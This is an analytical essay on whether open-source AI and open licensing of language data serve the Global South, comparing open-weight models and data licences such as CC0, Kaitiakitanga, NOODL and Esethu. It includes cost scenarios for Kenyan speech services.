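Most models that companies call open source today come with weights and little else. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives "open weights" as the main meaning of "open source" in AI. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads that were of models whose makers disclosed their training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. By then, open-weight models had overtaken models that met the OSI definition in downloads. People in the Global South can therefore get more capable models than before, but they can find out less about what went into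 them.

### How the OSI drafted its definition

The OSI began work on the definition in 2022. It started from the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, which the free software movement had set out in the 1980s. In 2024 volunteers formed working groups around four systems, including Llama 2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, and voted on which components each freedom required. Anyone could join a group, comment on drafts in an online forum or attend a town hall.

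The volunteers included people who worked on African languages. The Open Source Initiative's *Deshni Govender* is an interview with the South African lead of FAIR Forward, a German development programme for AI. Govender joined because a minority of countries shapes the course of AI for everyone. Govender argues that much African knowledge is passed down orally and that outsiders build systems about communities without working with them. Govender also worried about free-riding and wanted small businesses to be able to share their work while tracking companies that profit from it without giving back.

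The finished definition contains no such mechanism. Users must be free to use an open-source system for any purpose, so a system would not qualify if its developer barred companies from taking without giving back. *Can Open Scholarly Practices Redress Epistemic Injustice?* found that communities want a say in the conditions of sharing, but the definition leaves out most such conditions, even though the process that produced it was fairly open. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls the authority to decide what openness means "definitional power". Govender had a say in the process, but the definition followed the software tradition.

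The main dispute was about training data. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, reports that one side wants developers to release all of it, arguing that "open source" otherwise means little. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software users' rights, took this view in 2024. The other side replies that copyright and privacy law make full release impractical, so hardly any model would qualify. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which lists open technologies for use in development, requires developers to release all the data.

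People in the Global South have reasons to support either side. Without the data, Kenyan website owners cannot check whether a model was trained on their work, and a vague description of the data may leave out a great deal. But a strict rule would deny the open-source label to a community that trained a model on sacred stories or patients' voices and rightly kept the recordings private. The OSI cited indigenous knowledge as a reason not to require full release. A company that copies the public web has little excuse for keeping its list of sources secret, but a community that withholds its own recordings is exercising the kind of control that many critics of openness want it to have.

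A single pass mark for openness makes this distinction hard to draw. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project and led it for more than 25 years, would make the OSI definition the minimum for public funding and give more support to projects that publish more. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) want lawmakers to decide component by component. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made a related argument in February 2026 at a panel in Delhi held around India's AI Impact Summit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), Nelson said that the Biden administration had treated openness as a gradient. The current administration treats a model as either open or closed. Nelson added that the early open-source movement cared about accountability and shifting power, and that people are now expected to settle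 for model weights.

Paris and colleagues used software to sort 224,123 research abstracts containing the word "open" or "openness", and identified 98 concepts, from open surgery to open science. They grouped these under interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness. They note that discussions of open AI give little emphasis to inclusiveness, although it is part of what openness means in other fields.

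### The case for openness

A developer in Kampala can start working with an open model the same day, without signing a contract or explaining why they want it. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3 to build its Sunflower models in 2025. They cover 31 Ugandan languages and, in Sunbird's own tests, understood most of them better than any other model. Few large companies would have built them, because many of these languages offer almost no market.

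Adapting an open-weight model can raise its test scores considerably. Atlas-Chat, released in late 2024, is a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 adapted for Darija, the Arabic of Morocco, without Google's involvement. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Darija, the nine-billion-parameter version scored about 58 per cent, against about 36 per cent for the original Gemma 2 of the same size. It also beat a larger model built for Arabic by 13 points. The questions were translations, so the test measures understanding of Darija more than knowledge of Morocco, but the gain is still substantial.

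Cost is another advantage. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's proprietary Claude Fable 5 in a test of web-page design, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's latest survey. At list prices, a million tokens of output cost 4.40 dollars from GLM-5.2 and 50 dollars from Claude Fable 5. In United Nations University's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, Tshilidzi Marwala, the South African engineer who heads the university, gives the example of a health ministry building a system for responding to epidemics. Marwala argues that open systems give the ministry autonomy because it can adapt them to local conditions and owes no continuing licence fees.

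Open weights also protect users when a model is withdrawn or changed. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds. It lifted the controls within weeks, but Baker takes the episode as proof that decisions made abroad can cut off a service. A hospital running a downloaded model would not have been affected. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the online forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that people who run open models at home value being able to work offline, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid updates that silently change how a model behaves. They also complained of steep learning curves and weak hardware. Since they are enthusiasts, an ordinary clinic would probably find it harder.

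### Whose open models lead

By late 2026 Chinese companies led in open weights. 凤凰网 reports that most of the popular open models on Hugging Face came from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, and that developers had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. The best open models trailed leading proprietary ones by two to five months. In November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by number of parameters. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to figures Baker published in July.

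Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, told the Delhi panel that China had used open source to catch up, as Google had once used Android to enter the smartphone market. She argued that "middle powers", which cannot afford to build everything themselves, could do the same in coalitions, though open source would not solve every problem. In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), the policy advocate Martin Tisné also argues for a shared set of open tools. He thinks almost no country can control every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and that sovereignty should mean resilience rather than ownership.

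China's success shows that openness can help a challenger, but China also had capital, engineers and a vast home market. The possible partners Bouverot named were Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland, India, Japan and Australia, none of which is in Africa or Latin America. For models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1 per cent of downloads to China, 15.8 per cent to the United States and 3.4 per cent to India. No African or Latin American country is among the leaders here either, though a third of downloads went to models by unaffiliated users, some of whom may live in those regions.

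Countries that switch from American services to Chinese open-weight models also remain dependent on a foreign developer, though less so. Baker points out that adopters learn little about how the developer trained the model and cannot steer its future development, and recommends that they prepare an exit plan. When a student in the Delhi audience asked about Chinese models' political slant, Nelson, who had not worked with them, replied that users should be able to tune some of it out. That is an advantage over a closed service if users notice the slant and can afford the tuning.

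### The capacity objection

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Nature* in 2024 against expecting too much of openness. They accepted that the most open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend them, but building and running AI on a large scale also takes data, human labour, computing power and software tools, which a few companies dominate. Openness can even strengthen those companies. Developers build most models with PyTorch, created by Meta, and TensorFlow, created by Google. Both are free, so outsiders learn to work in ways that suit the two companies and fix faults in their tools without pay.

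Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, restated the argument in an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the Delhi summit. Whittaker objects to the claim that open models break up concentrated power, not to open models themselves. Signal uses a small one that runs entirely on the phone and finds faces in photographs so that users can blur them.

Computing power is the clearest example. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that such a lead tends to grow because computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Researchers outside the big technology companies can study small models but cannot reproduce the largest ones, so they have no good way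 to challenge the companies' claims about those models.

"The Paradox of Open" extends the objection from models to everything people share. Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski, who had campaigned for open licences for years, wrote the essay in 2021 when they founded Open Future, a European think tank. The open movement began as a fight against publishers and film studios that locked up knowledge, and it assumed that free access would mainly help people without power. Keller and Tarkowski argue that openness challenges concentrated power but also adds to it, because once a few platforms dominate the internet, open resources mostly help "those with the best means to make use of them".

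Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) reports that AI training datasets had used a quarter of all openly licensed photographs, or 100 million images. Some of these datasets were used to train face recognition systems. The people in the pictures had often not chosen the licence, and the photographers had chosen it with very different uses in mind.

James Boyle, a Scottish legal scholar and early leader of Creative Commons, answered with a parody in Open Future's *Misunderestimating openness*. He imagines disappointed free speech campaigners who notice that the rich own the newspapers and propose "free-ish" speech instead. The analogy is a good warning that removing a freedom may hurt the weak more than the powerful, even when the powerful benefit most from it, and that limiting their power may be the better remedy. For example, a rule requiring everyone who uses African recordings to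 ask for permission could stop a student from using them but only delay a multinational company with lawyers.

The analogy with a free press is weaker for the people who supply the data, because a free press does not need anyone to donate their voice. The Kenyan collection needed 4,700 speakers, who can reasonably ask who gains from the recordings even if they support the right to use them.

### One dataset, two companies

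Suppose the student starts a small company in Nairobi. The company and a multinational both want to use the Kenyan recordings to build a telephone service that answers farmers' questions in their own languages. In the first year, 100,000 farmers each ask one question a day. Each question lasts a minute, and each answer is 500 tokens long. A speech model transcribes the question, and GLM-5.2, billed at its list price, writes the reply.

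The other prices are assumptions:

- A rented high-end chip costs 3 dollars an hour, roughly what cloud companies charged in 2025, and processes 50 hours of speech in that time, whether training or transcribing.
- Adapting an open speech model takes ten passes through the 3,000 hours of recordings, and each company needs ten attempts to get it right.
- The Nairobi company employs three people for a year at 20,000 dollars each.
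- The multinational assigns five engineers for three months, at an annual cost of 200,000 dollars each.

One attempt processes 30,000 hours of speech, which takes 600 chip-hours and costs 1,800 dollars.

| First-year cost in dollars | Nairobi company | Multinational |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting the speech model | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Transcribing questions | 36,500 | 36,500 |
| Writing answers | 80,300 | 80,300 |
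| Staff | 60,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 194,800 | 384,800 |

The Nairobi company needs only half as much money as the multinational, but it has to raise it. Its bill is nearly 90 times Kenya's annual economic output per person. The multinational's bill equals a little over one minute of Meta's 2024 revenue, which was about 164.5 billion dollars. A company of that size could also afford to train on far more speech. At the same prices, one pass through the 4.3 million hours of untranscribed recordings that Meta used would cost about 258,000 dollars, more than the Nairobi company's whole budget.

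The multinational would probably reach farmers first. Its engineers finish in three months, and the company can add the service to an app that farmers already have, as Meta could with WhatsApp. If the Nairobi company spends six months looking for a grant and a year on development, it launches more than a year later. It then has to persuade farmers to leave a free service for one that may charge.

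Openness still saves the smaller company a lot of money. Without it, the company would have paid speakers about 48,000 dollars for the same number of validated hours. If it also had to buy answers from Claude Fable 5, they would cost 912,500 dollars instead of 80,300. The total bill would be about 1.08 million dollars, so openness cuts it by roughly four fifths. This probably overstates the saving, because cheaper proprietary models exist and some of the price difference has nothing to do with openness. But relative to each company's budget, the saving is worth far more to the one in Nairobi, which is the main reason to doubt that equal terms simply favour the strong.

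The result also depends on the language. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers and attracts large companies, so a local company may lose out to them. Dholuo has about five million speakers, and Maasai far fewer. If no multinational wants those markets, the open recordings and the open speech model may be what make any service possible. Farmers may not mind who built a service that works, but they would have a stake in local ownership if a multinational later charged for it, withdrew it or ignored complaints about bad advice. The capacity objection is therefore strongest for languages with commercial value.

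### The Delhi declaration and "commonswashing"

The Delhi summit's declaration, which has 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Kenya and the European Union, mentions open source once (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026). It says that open-source applications and other accessible approaches, "where appropriate", can help AI systems to spread and adapt. It also takes note of a "Global AI Impact Commons", a voluntary platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. The declaration is non-binding and promises no money or computing power.

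Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, welcome the attention to open source but warn of "commonswashing". Companies already use "openwashing" to make a restricted product sound open. Commonswashing presents something as a shared resource when its contributors have no control over it. Chandrasekhar and Ávila fear that small countries will build up data and tools in good faith and become a free training ground for large AI companies.

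An open licence lets anyone copy, change and run a resource, but a commons also needs rules that return value to the community and give its members a say in plans and limits. Wikipedia has a community that makes rules, and it has begun to charge AI companies for convenient access to its content while keeping the content itself free. The Kenyan recordings have an open licence and a disclaimer, but their speakers have no comparable community to make rules.

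Chandrasekhar and Ávila also compare the declaration with recent trade agreements. The United States' agreements with India and Indonesia, like the European Union's with the South American bloc Mercosur, require governments to protect data flows and trade secrets, while the declaration places no obligations on them. This contrast is stronger evidence than the declaration's vagueness, since most summit declarations are vague. It shows that governments that praise shared resources can write binding rules when they want to. It does not show that anyone meant to deceive, and the Impact Commons might still adopt rules that give contributors a say.

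At the Delhi panel, Astha Kapoor of the Indian research organisation Aapti Institute similarly called openness "quite a dangerous frame" for the Global South when its purpose is to increase adoption. Kapoor warned that it can draw money away from health and education, and that people can end up working to bring their languages online so that companies can test models built elsewhere. Kapoor cited India's experience with digital public infrastructure, open systems for identity and payments that anyone may build on. Once people were using these systems, the companies with the most money came to innovate there.

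UPI, India's public payment system, fits Kapoor's description, though Kapoor did not name a case. Openness gave hundreds of millions of Indians a free and convenient way to pay, but it left the market concentrated, with two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, handling most transactions. Kapoor wants openness to mean dialogue and a fair distribution of value, as well as access.

The journalist Karen Hao argued to the panel that Silicon Valley uses "scale" to mean one company serving everyone, but it could mean many communities each building small models of their own. Hao's example was Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. The station asked its community whether people wanted a speech-recognition tool and explained what the tool would need. Because people trusted the station, it collected enough recordings in a few days to train one. It built on DeepSpeech, an open model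 from Mozilla, which cost less than starting from scratch.

### What openness changes about exclusion

Openness reduces cost more than it reduces the other four sources of exclusion in the opening argument. It can remove the price of the data and the model, as the Nairobi example shows, but developers still have to pay for wages, computing power and marketing. Public computing centres or grants could cover some of these costs, and each grant would cover more of a project if the data and model were free.

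Open release gives people with the skills to adapt a model some control over its purpose. Sunbird, for example, could adapt Qwen to Ugandan languages without asking Alibaba.

Open release does little to change what gets recorded, because publishing a corpus reveals its gaps but does not fill them. It has a greater but still partial effect on the concepts used in labels and tests. Further training can teach a model a neglected language, as Atlas-Chat shows, but changing the judgements the model learned from labellers requires new rankings.

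Open release does not give users control over future releases. Baker mentions reports that China may consider limits of its own on access to its best models. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen's weights, Sunbird could keep using the version it has but would have no newer one to adapt.

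## Licences and community control over language data

A licence is permission, given in advance by the owner, to use some material. An open licence gives everyone the same permission, and the owner cannot withdraw it from users who follow its terms. Someone who records two hours of Dholuo for an open dataset therefore makes a lasting decision, often without knowing who will use the recordings. Māori and African groups have responded by writing licences with more conditions.

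### What CC0 and CC BY allow

Most African projects that share language data choose between two Creative Commons tools. CC0 waives copyright and related rights as far as the law allows, so anyone may copy, change and sell the data without crediting its makers. CC BY permits the same uses but requires users to credit the makers and indicate any changes. Neither lets the makers charge a fee or forbid particular uses or users. A third option, CC BY-SA, adds a "share-alike" rule that requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence.

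Tarkowski quotes Okorie, who found in workshops that many people working in African language technology used open licences without fully understanding them.

Okorie and Omino illustrate the dilemma with two fictional Kenyan developers, Nthenya and Lungati, who build a set of labelled crop photographs with local farmers. A licence that bans commercial use and adaptation would stop a large company from profiting from the photographs, but it would also stop a Kenyan firm from making a tool for the same farmers. An attribution licence would allow both. Neither licence would bring in money once the start-up grant ran out. Okorie and Omino compare these options to a poor man's two knives in an Igbo proverb, one blunt and the other missing its head.

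### Why some Common Voice contributors objected

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017 to give small developers the kind of speech data that large companies already had. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, other volunteers check the recordings, and Mozilla releases the dataset under CC0. More than a million people have contributed 36,000 hours in about 300 languages, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*.

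In 2025 Mozilla told contributors that it was acting on requests they had made over eight years, including for licences other than CC0. It did not say how many people had asked. One reason for the discontent, according to Maseno University's *Common Voice*, is that communities with a long history of exploitation may see little appeal in giving their data to foreign technology companies for no economic return.

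Individual contributors in small languages also record more speech. The million contributors have supplied about two minutes each on average. In one release of the Dholuo data, 46 people had recorded 120 hours, or more than two and a half hours each, according to the Common Voice datasheet. Volunteers had validated only 30 of those hours. Someone who has recorded that much, and whose voice makes up a noticeable share of the available Dholuo speech, has more reason to care what happens to the recordings.

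Mozilla kept the existing datasets under CC0 because it could not withdraw the waiver from people who already had the data. For new datasets, it promised a choice of CC BY, CC BY-SA or a customised licence such as NOODL, the tiered licence that Okorie and Omino designed.

### The Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla's larger response was a separate platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, where owners publish data on their own terms. It became an independent British company in May 2026, and its parent promised it up to 10 million dollars. By then more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets on it, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026).

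Dataset owners on Mozilla Data Collective may choose an existing licence or write their own, admit only some kinds of user, and ask for payment, recognition or something in exchange. The company says users must prove who they are and sign a binding contract. Owners can also require their approval of each request before anyone downloads the data. In May the company announced that owners would soon be able to set a price. They will keep the whole fee, and users will pay 5 per cent on top, so a dataset priced at 1,000 dollars will cost 1,050.

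These terms are generous to owners, but they leave the platform dependent on donations for some time, because it would have to handle 100 million dollars in licence fees to recover the 5 million that Mozilla had already spent on it. Whoever uploads the data controls it, usually a university or a company, so speakers have a say only if the uploader gives them one.

The platform has made it less clear what the standard licences allow. Since October 2025 it has been the only official source of Common Voice data, and the Mozilla Foundation requires users to open an account and accept its terms. The datasheet for Ngombale, a language of Cameroon, lists the licence as CC0 but forbids users to re-host or re-share the recordings (Common Voice (2026)), although CC0 allows both. Similarly, Digital Divide Data's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), a set of Kenyan speech recordings, combines CC BY with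 a rule that limits the data to research.

There may be good reasons for such rules. If everyone downloads from one place, it is easier to remove a speaker's recordings when the speaker asks. But a developer who relies on the CC0 label could break a contract without realising it.

### Te Hiku Media and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that Karen Hao praised in Delhi, decided against open release. In 2018 it held a competition to collect speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, producing 310 hours of speech matched to text. The first speech-recognition model trained on the recordings was about 86 per cent accurate. By 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku used, put the figure at 92 per cent.

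Lionbridge, an American firm that gathers training data for other companies, offered to pay Māori speakers for recordings. Te Hiku refused to co-operate because it did not want outside companies selling Māori-language services back to Māori.

Its Kaitiakitanga licence takes its name from the Māori word for guardianship. Under this idea, Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from, and does not own them outright. Hao described three conditions for access:

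- The user must respect Māori values.
- The user must stay within what the speakers consented to.
- The user must pass any benefits back to the Māori people.

The licence has no price list or tiers, so Te Hiku has to judge each request. Tarkowski quotes its makers' reasoning from the licence text: by simply open-sourcing their data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

Te Hiku still benefited from openness, through DeepSpeech, while keeping control of its own recordings. Its use of the software does not diminish it, but a rival company with the recordings could take over the small market for Māori speech tools. This is a reason to restrict the recordings, even though critics could call the arrangement one-sided.

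The licence protects only the recordings that Te Hiku holds. When OpenAI released its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, its paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori among the training data, more than four times what the competition had collected. Te Hiku's staff publicly objected that outsiders were again using the language without permission, but their licence gave them no claim over audio from elsewhere.

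### NOODL

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, turns a similar concern into standard terms that any African dataset owner can adopt. Okorie and Omino launched it in Dakar in September 2024, with colleagues from law and data science groups in South Africa and Kenya. Meta and the Mozilla Foundation funded Okorie's group. Omino belongs to CIPIT, the centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* sets out the main clauses:

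- **Who counts as a recipient.** The basic terms are for citizens and residents of developing countries, which means any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income.
- **What they may do.** They may use, change and share the data free of charge within developing countries, and the owner cannot revoke this permission.
- **Credit.** They must keep the names of the creators with the data.
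- **Share-alike.** Anyone who publishes an adapted version must use NOODL or a compatible licence. Before sending data to a rich country, they must check where the recipient is.
- **Benefits.** Users outside developing countries must pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before they use the data. The owner decides what to ask for, such as money, access to computers or an equal part in the work.
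- **Ending the licence.** A user who breaks the terms loses all rights but regains them by putting things right within 30 days. If a country becomes high-income, its users have five years to adjust.

CIPIT also offers a "split sheet", a form on which contributors record at the start each person's share of the work. The form helps them assign credit when dozens of people have made a dataset, and gives them a basis for dividing any income.

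The weakest point is commercial use by Africans. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside those countries, and CIPIT describes the rule in the same way. Tarkowski examined the legal text and found no general restriction on commercial use. The rule seems intended to keep communities from paying for products made with their own voices. If it applies, a Nairobi company could build a Dholuo service for farmers but could not charge them for it. It would be strange if an American company that had paid for access could charge them, but the descriptions do not make clear whether it could.

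### NOODL in use

By 7 April 2026 the Mozilla Data Collective listed at least ten NOODL datasets, fewer than 2 per cent of the platform's total. Tarkowski undercounted them that month by describing NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset, DhoNam, which contains 51 hours of Dholuo speech that 59 people recorded in late 2025.

Eight of the ten datasets came from the Institute of African Digital Humanities. The first was *Basaa-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2025), which appeared nearly three weeks before DhoNam, and the latest was *Bulu_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2026). The other six cover Suundi, Bomitaba, Ewondo, Bulu, Lingala and Bamun, all languages of Cameroon or the two Congos. The remaining dataset, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), contains English clips from Ugandan radio, with recordings in Acholi and other local languages to follow. NOODL has therefore spread beyond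 Kenya, but through only three organisations. DhoNam is still the largest of the ten by file size.

These organisations apply the licence differently. Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025) only "encouraged" users from developed countries to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers, for example through scholarships, translation tools or jobs, whereas the licence makes a benefit compulsory. Yet the same page forbids users to re-share the recordings, although re-sharing is allowed under the licence.

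The terms for Lingala are much stricter. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026) is open only to researchers, who may not modify it, publish work derived from it or use it for generative AI without the owner's permission. The dataset is meant for testing text-to-speech programs, but users may not train a model that imitates the speakers. Voice cloning is a real danger because there are only two speakers. Still, a Congolese developer who sees the NOODL label and expects to build a product with the dataset will find that the terms don't allow it.

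### Esethu

Lelapa AI, the African research lab that wanted better terms for Africa alone, wrote its own licence with the transcription company Way With Words. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) released the licence in *The Esethu Framework*, along with ten hours of isiXhosa speech, which eight paid speakers read from a South African government magazine. IsiXhosa has about 8 million native speakers, but only around 61 hours of speech were publicly available. In a test on 40 minutes of speech by two people, an open model from Meta got 35.6 per cent of words wrong before further training on the new recordings and 31.0 per cent afterwards.

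The Esethu licence allows research and other non-commercial uses under CC BY-NC-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source and share adaptations under the same terms. Commercial users must request a separate agreement and pay a fee, but African companies are exempt from the fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates abroad but its largest shareholding is African.

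The commercial agreement also requires all proceeds to go towards producing more isiXhosa data, or data in another African language if the parties agree. This is more definite than NOODL, where each owner has to work out what benefit to ask for. It is also narrower, because the fees can pay isiXhosa speakers to make more recordings but cannot fund a school or a clinic.

#### The projected growth from 10 to 893 hours

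Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1 per cent of the original cost of the dataset and rises by 20 per cent each quarter. As a share of the original cost, the year's revenue is then:

3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) = 16.1 per cent

If each new hour costs as much as the old ones, this pays for about 1.6 more hours, and the dataset ends the year at 11.6 hours.

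More generous assumptions make little difference. If revenue rose by 20 per cent every month, it would total about 40 per cent of the original cost, enough to reach 14 hours. If the 1 per cent applied to the cost of the growing dataset, the dataset would reach 11.7 hours. Reaching 893 hours would take about 88 times the original cost, some 550 times the fee revenue.

Rajab and colleagues probably based their projection of 893 hours on the planned number of speakers, not on the revenue. The eight speakers recorded an average of 1.25 hours each. The projection is for 100 speakers by April, 300 by July and 700 by the end of the year, and at the same rate 700 speakers would record 875 hours. Rajab and colleagues mention no grant, investment or fall in costs that would pay for those speakers. They also describe the growth as about 50-fold, although going from 10 to 893 hours is 89-fold.

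The mistake removes the evidence that fees can sustain a dataset, though the licence may still be a good idea. Even doubling the ten hours in a year would require monthly fees averaging more than 8 per cent of the original cost, and Rajab and colleagues report no sales yet.

### Three users under five sets of terms

Suppose a Kenyan start-up and an American company each want to sell a voice service, and a European university wants to study speech recognition. The table shows what each would have to do to use a dataset under each set of terms.

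| | Kenyan start-up | European university | American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| CC BY | Give credit | Give credit | Give credit |
| Kaitiakitanga | Ask Te Hiku and return benefits to Māori | Ask Te Hiku and return benefits to Māori | Ask Te Hiku and return benefits to Māori |
| NOODL | Give credit and share adaptations alike; may be barred from selling in Kenya | Provide a benefit first, give credit and share alike | Provide a benefit first, give credit and share alike |
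| Esethu | Ask for a commercial agreement, with no fee | Give credit and share alike | Ask for a commercial agreement and pay a fee |

NOODL and Esethu differ most in how they treat the university. Under NOODL, a doctoral student in Helsinki must negotiate a benefit, just as a large company would, while Esethu lets the student start work at once. Esethu also seems better for the Kenyan start-up, because it gives the start-up a clear right to sell at home. Te Hiku's licence gives the start-up no advantage over the American company, which makes sense because neither has any connection with the Māori.

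However, the university's free access creates a loophole. Researchers could train a model on the isiXhosa recordings and publish the weights, and a company could then use the model. Esethu's non-commercial condition would stop this only if a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, and lawyers disagree about that.

### Whether a tiered licence is open

NOODL's designers first met resistance from advocates of openness. The Open Definition, the usual standard for open data, does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person or group, and the Open Source Initiative has the same rule for software. All three alternative licences break this rule.

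Okorie and Omino reply that a licence can still be open if it lets everyone have some access and use. Tarkowski similarly argues that NOODL is neither proprietary nor closed. This definition of "open" is too broad, since it would also cover a shop that sells to anyone at different prices. A better defence is that fairness sometimes matters more than openness. Companies already put other aims ahead of openness when it suits them, as Meta does by setting extra terms for very large companies in its Llama licences.

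Tarkowski also notes that free software lawyers changed their licences when companies found ways to benefit without giving back. The Affero GPL, for example, covers companies that run modified software on their servers without distributing it. But its obligations apply to everyone, so the software remains open by the usual definition. NOODL goes further by making its terms depend on who the user is.

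"Tiered" is an accurate label and would avoid the argument, but a project that stops using the word "open" could lose a funder that requires open licences.

Share-alike rules can also prevent developers from combining datasets. Uganda's MakerereNLP project released its text and speech under CC BY-SA. A developer who merges that data with a NOODL dataset and an Esethu dataset has to publish the result under all three licences at once, which is impossible. This would most hurt African developers who need to combine small datasets. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that adding another licence may confuse people, and they want tools that show which licences are compatible.

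### How much the law protects

A licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful", as an English judge explained in the seventeenth-century case *Thomas v Sorrell*. If the law already allows a use, no licence is needed. Nobody owns Dholuo words or grammar. Copyright and related rights can cover recordings and the sentences that speakers read aloud, but their reach varies by country, and a company can argue that training a model does not infringe them.

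A 2019 EU directive gives research organisations the right to copy material they have lawful access to, so that they can analyse it by computer for scientific research, and a contract cannot take that right away. The university in the table might therefore be free to ignore a restriction on analysis once it has the recordings. The owner could still refuse to hand them over until the university has provided a benefit.

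Okorie and Omino reply that copyright is only one of the rights involved. Contracts, confidentiality, data protection law and technical locks also let owners set conditions. This is why the Mozilla Data Collective's identity checks may protect speakers more than the wording of any licence. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it does not bind someone who obtains a leaked copy.

Enforcement is difficult even when the law is clear. Okorie and Omino concede that owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms of a public dataset, let alone sue them. They want governments to set a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. NOODL also takes more work than CC BY, because people have to agree on benefits and check that they are delivered. Tarkowski, writing four months after DhoNam's release, names no benefit that a user has provided.

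Licence terms can affect behaviour even when nobody enforces them. A large company's lawyers will probably tell it to avoid data with unclear obligations or to ask before using it, and asking would give Dholuo speakers a contact they didn't have before. The terms have the least effect on small or anonymous developers, who have less reputation to lose.

### Who gets the better terms

Tarkowski mainly criticises NOODL for giving Chinese companies the easier terms, but the problem is wider than China. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand and a Mapuche language project in Chile would have to provide a benefit to use Dholuo data, because the World Bank classes the two countries as high-income. CIPIT's definition covers people who are both citizens and residents of a developing country, so it excludes a Kenyan student living in Berlin, although Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" such countries.

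Esethu's test also has gaps. Many African start-ups register in the American state of Delaware because investors prefer it, and such a start-up would pay the fee if investors abroad held the largest stake. A foreign-owned company registered and headquartered in Johannesburg would pay nothing.

The argument for these rules is that they are easy to apply. A dataset owner in Kisumu can look up a country on the World Bank's list but cannot audit a company's accounts. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one option and that different sectors may need different terms. A threshold based on revenue or number of users, as in the Llama licences, would better match their concern about unequal resources. It would put Alibaba in the same tier as Google, and a Finnish student in the same tier as a Kenyan one.

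### Users who go elsewhere

Extra licence conditions may drive away people who would have built something useful. If Meta's staff had to negotiate a benefit for each of the 1,600 languages in its speech models and finished one negotiation a week, the work would take about 30 years. A company in that position would probably drop the smallest languages first, and their speakers would lose the most.

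Supporters of NOODL consider this friction useful because it makes companies deal with speakers they would otherwise ignore. Tarkowski adds that the licence is not necessarily meant to scale. This approach works if a community has another way to get the tools it wants, as Te Hiku did, but a community with no engineers may be left with a protected dataset that nobody uses.

A community's bargaining power also depends on whether users need its data. A company that wants Dholuo speech can avoid DhoNam's conditions by using the Common Voice recordings under CC0, the larger Kenyan collection under CC BY or Google's WAXAL. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led both DhoNam and the Kenyan collection, but the two had different funders, which may help to explain their different licences. A community that has released some of its speech openly can still ask for something in return for the rest, but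 it has less bargaining power unless the new data includes something the open data lacks, such as medical conversations or an unrecorded dialect.

### Who decides for the speakers

DhoNam has one of the better processes for choosing a licence. Researchers held workshops at which representatives of the Dholuo community learned about different licences and helped choose one. But CIPIT, where NOODL's co-designer works, supported the consultation, and the Mozilla Foundation had set up the pilot to develop a community-centred licence. The representatives may have preferred NOODL on its merits, but they did not hear about it from neutral advisers. The 59 speakers were also young, with nearly half under 30 and none over 60.

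A licensing decision has less legitimacy when a single institute makes it. The two people who recorded the Lingala dataset are entitled to control the use of their own voices, but neither they nor the institute can speak for the language's roughly 15 million native speakers, many of whom might be glad to have a speech tool that is free to use. Amara Hub is in a different position because it licenses a collection of radio clips whose original audio still belongs to the broadcasters.

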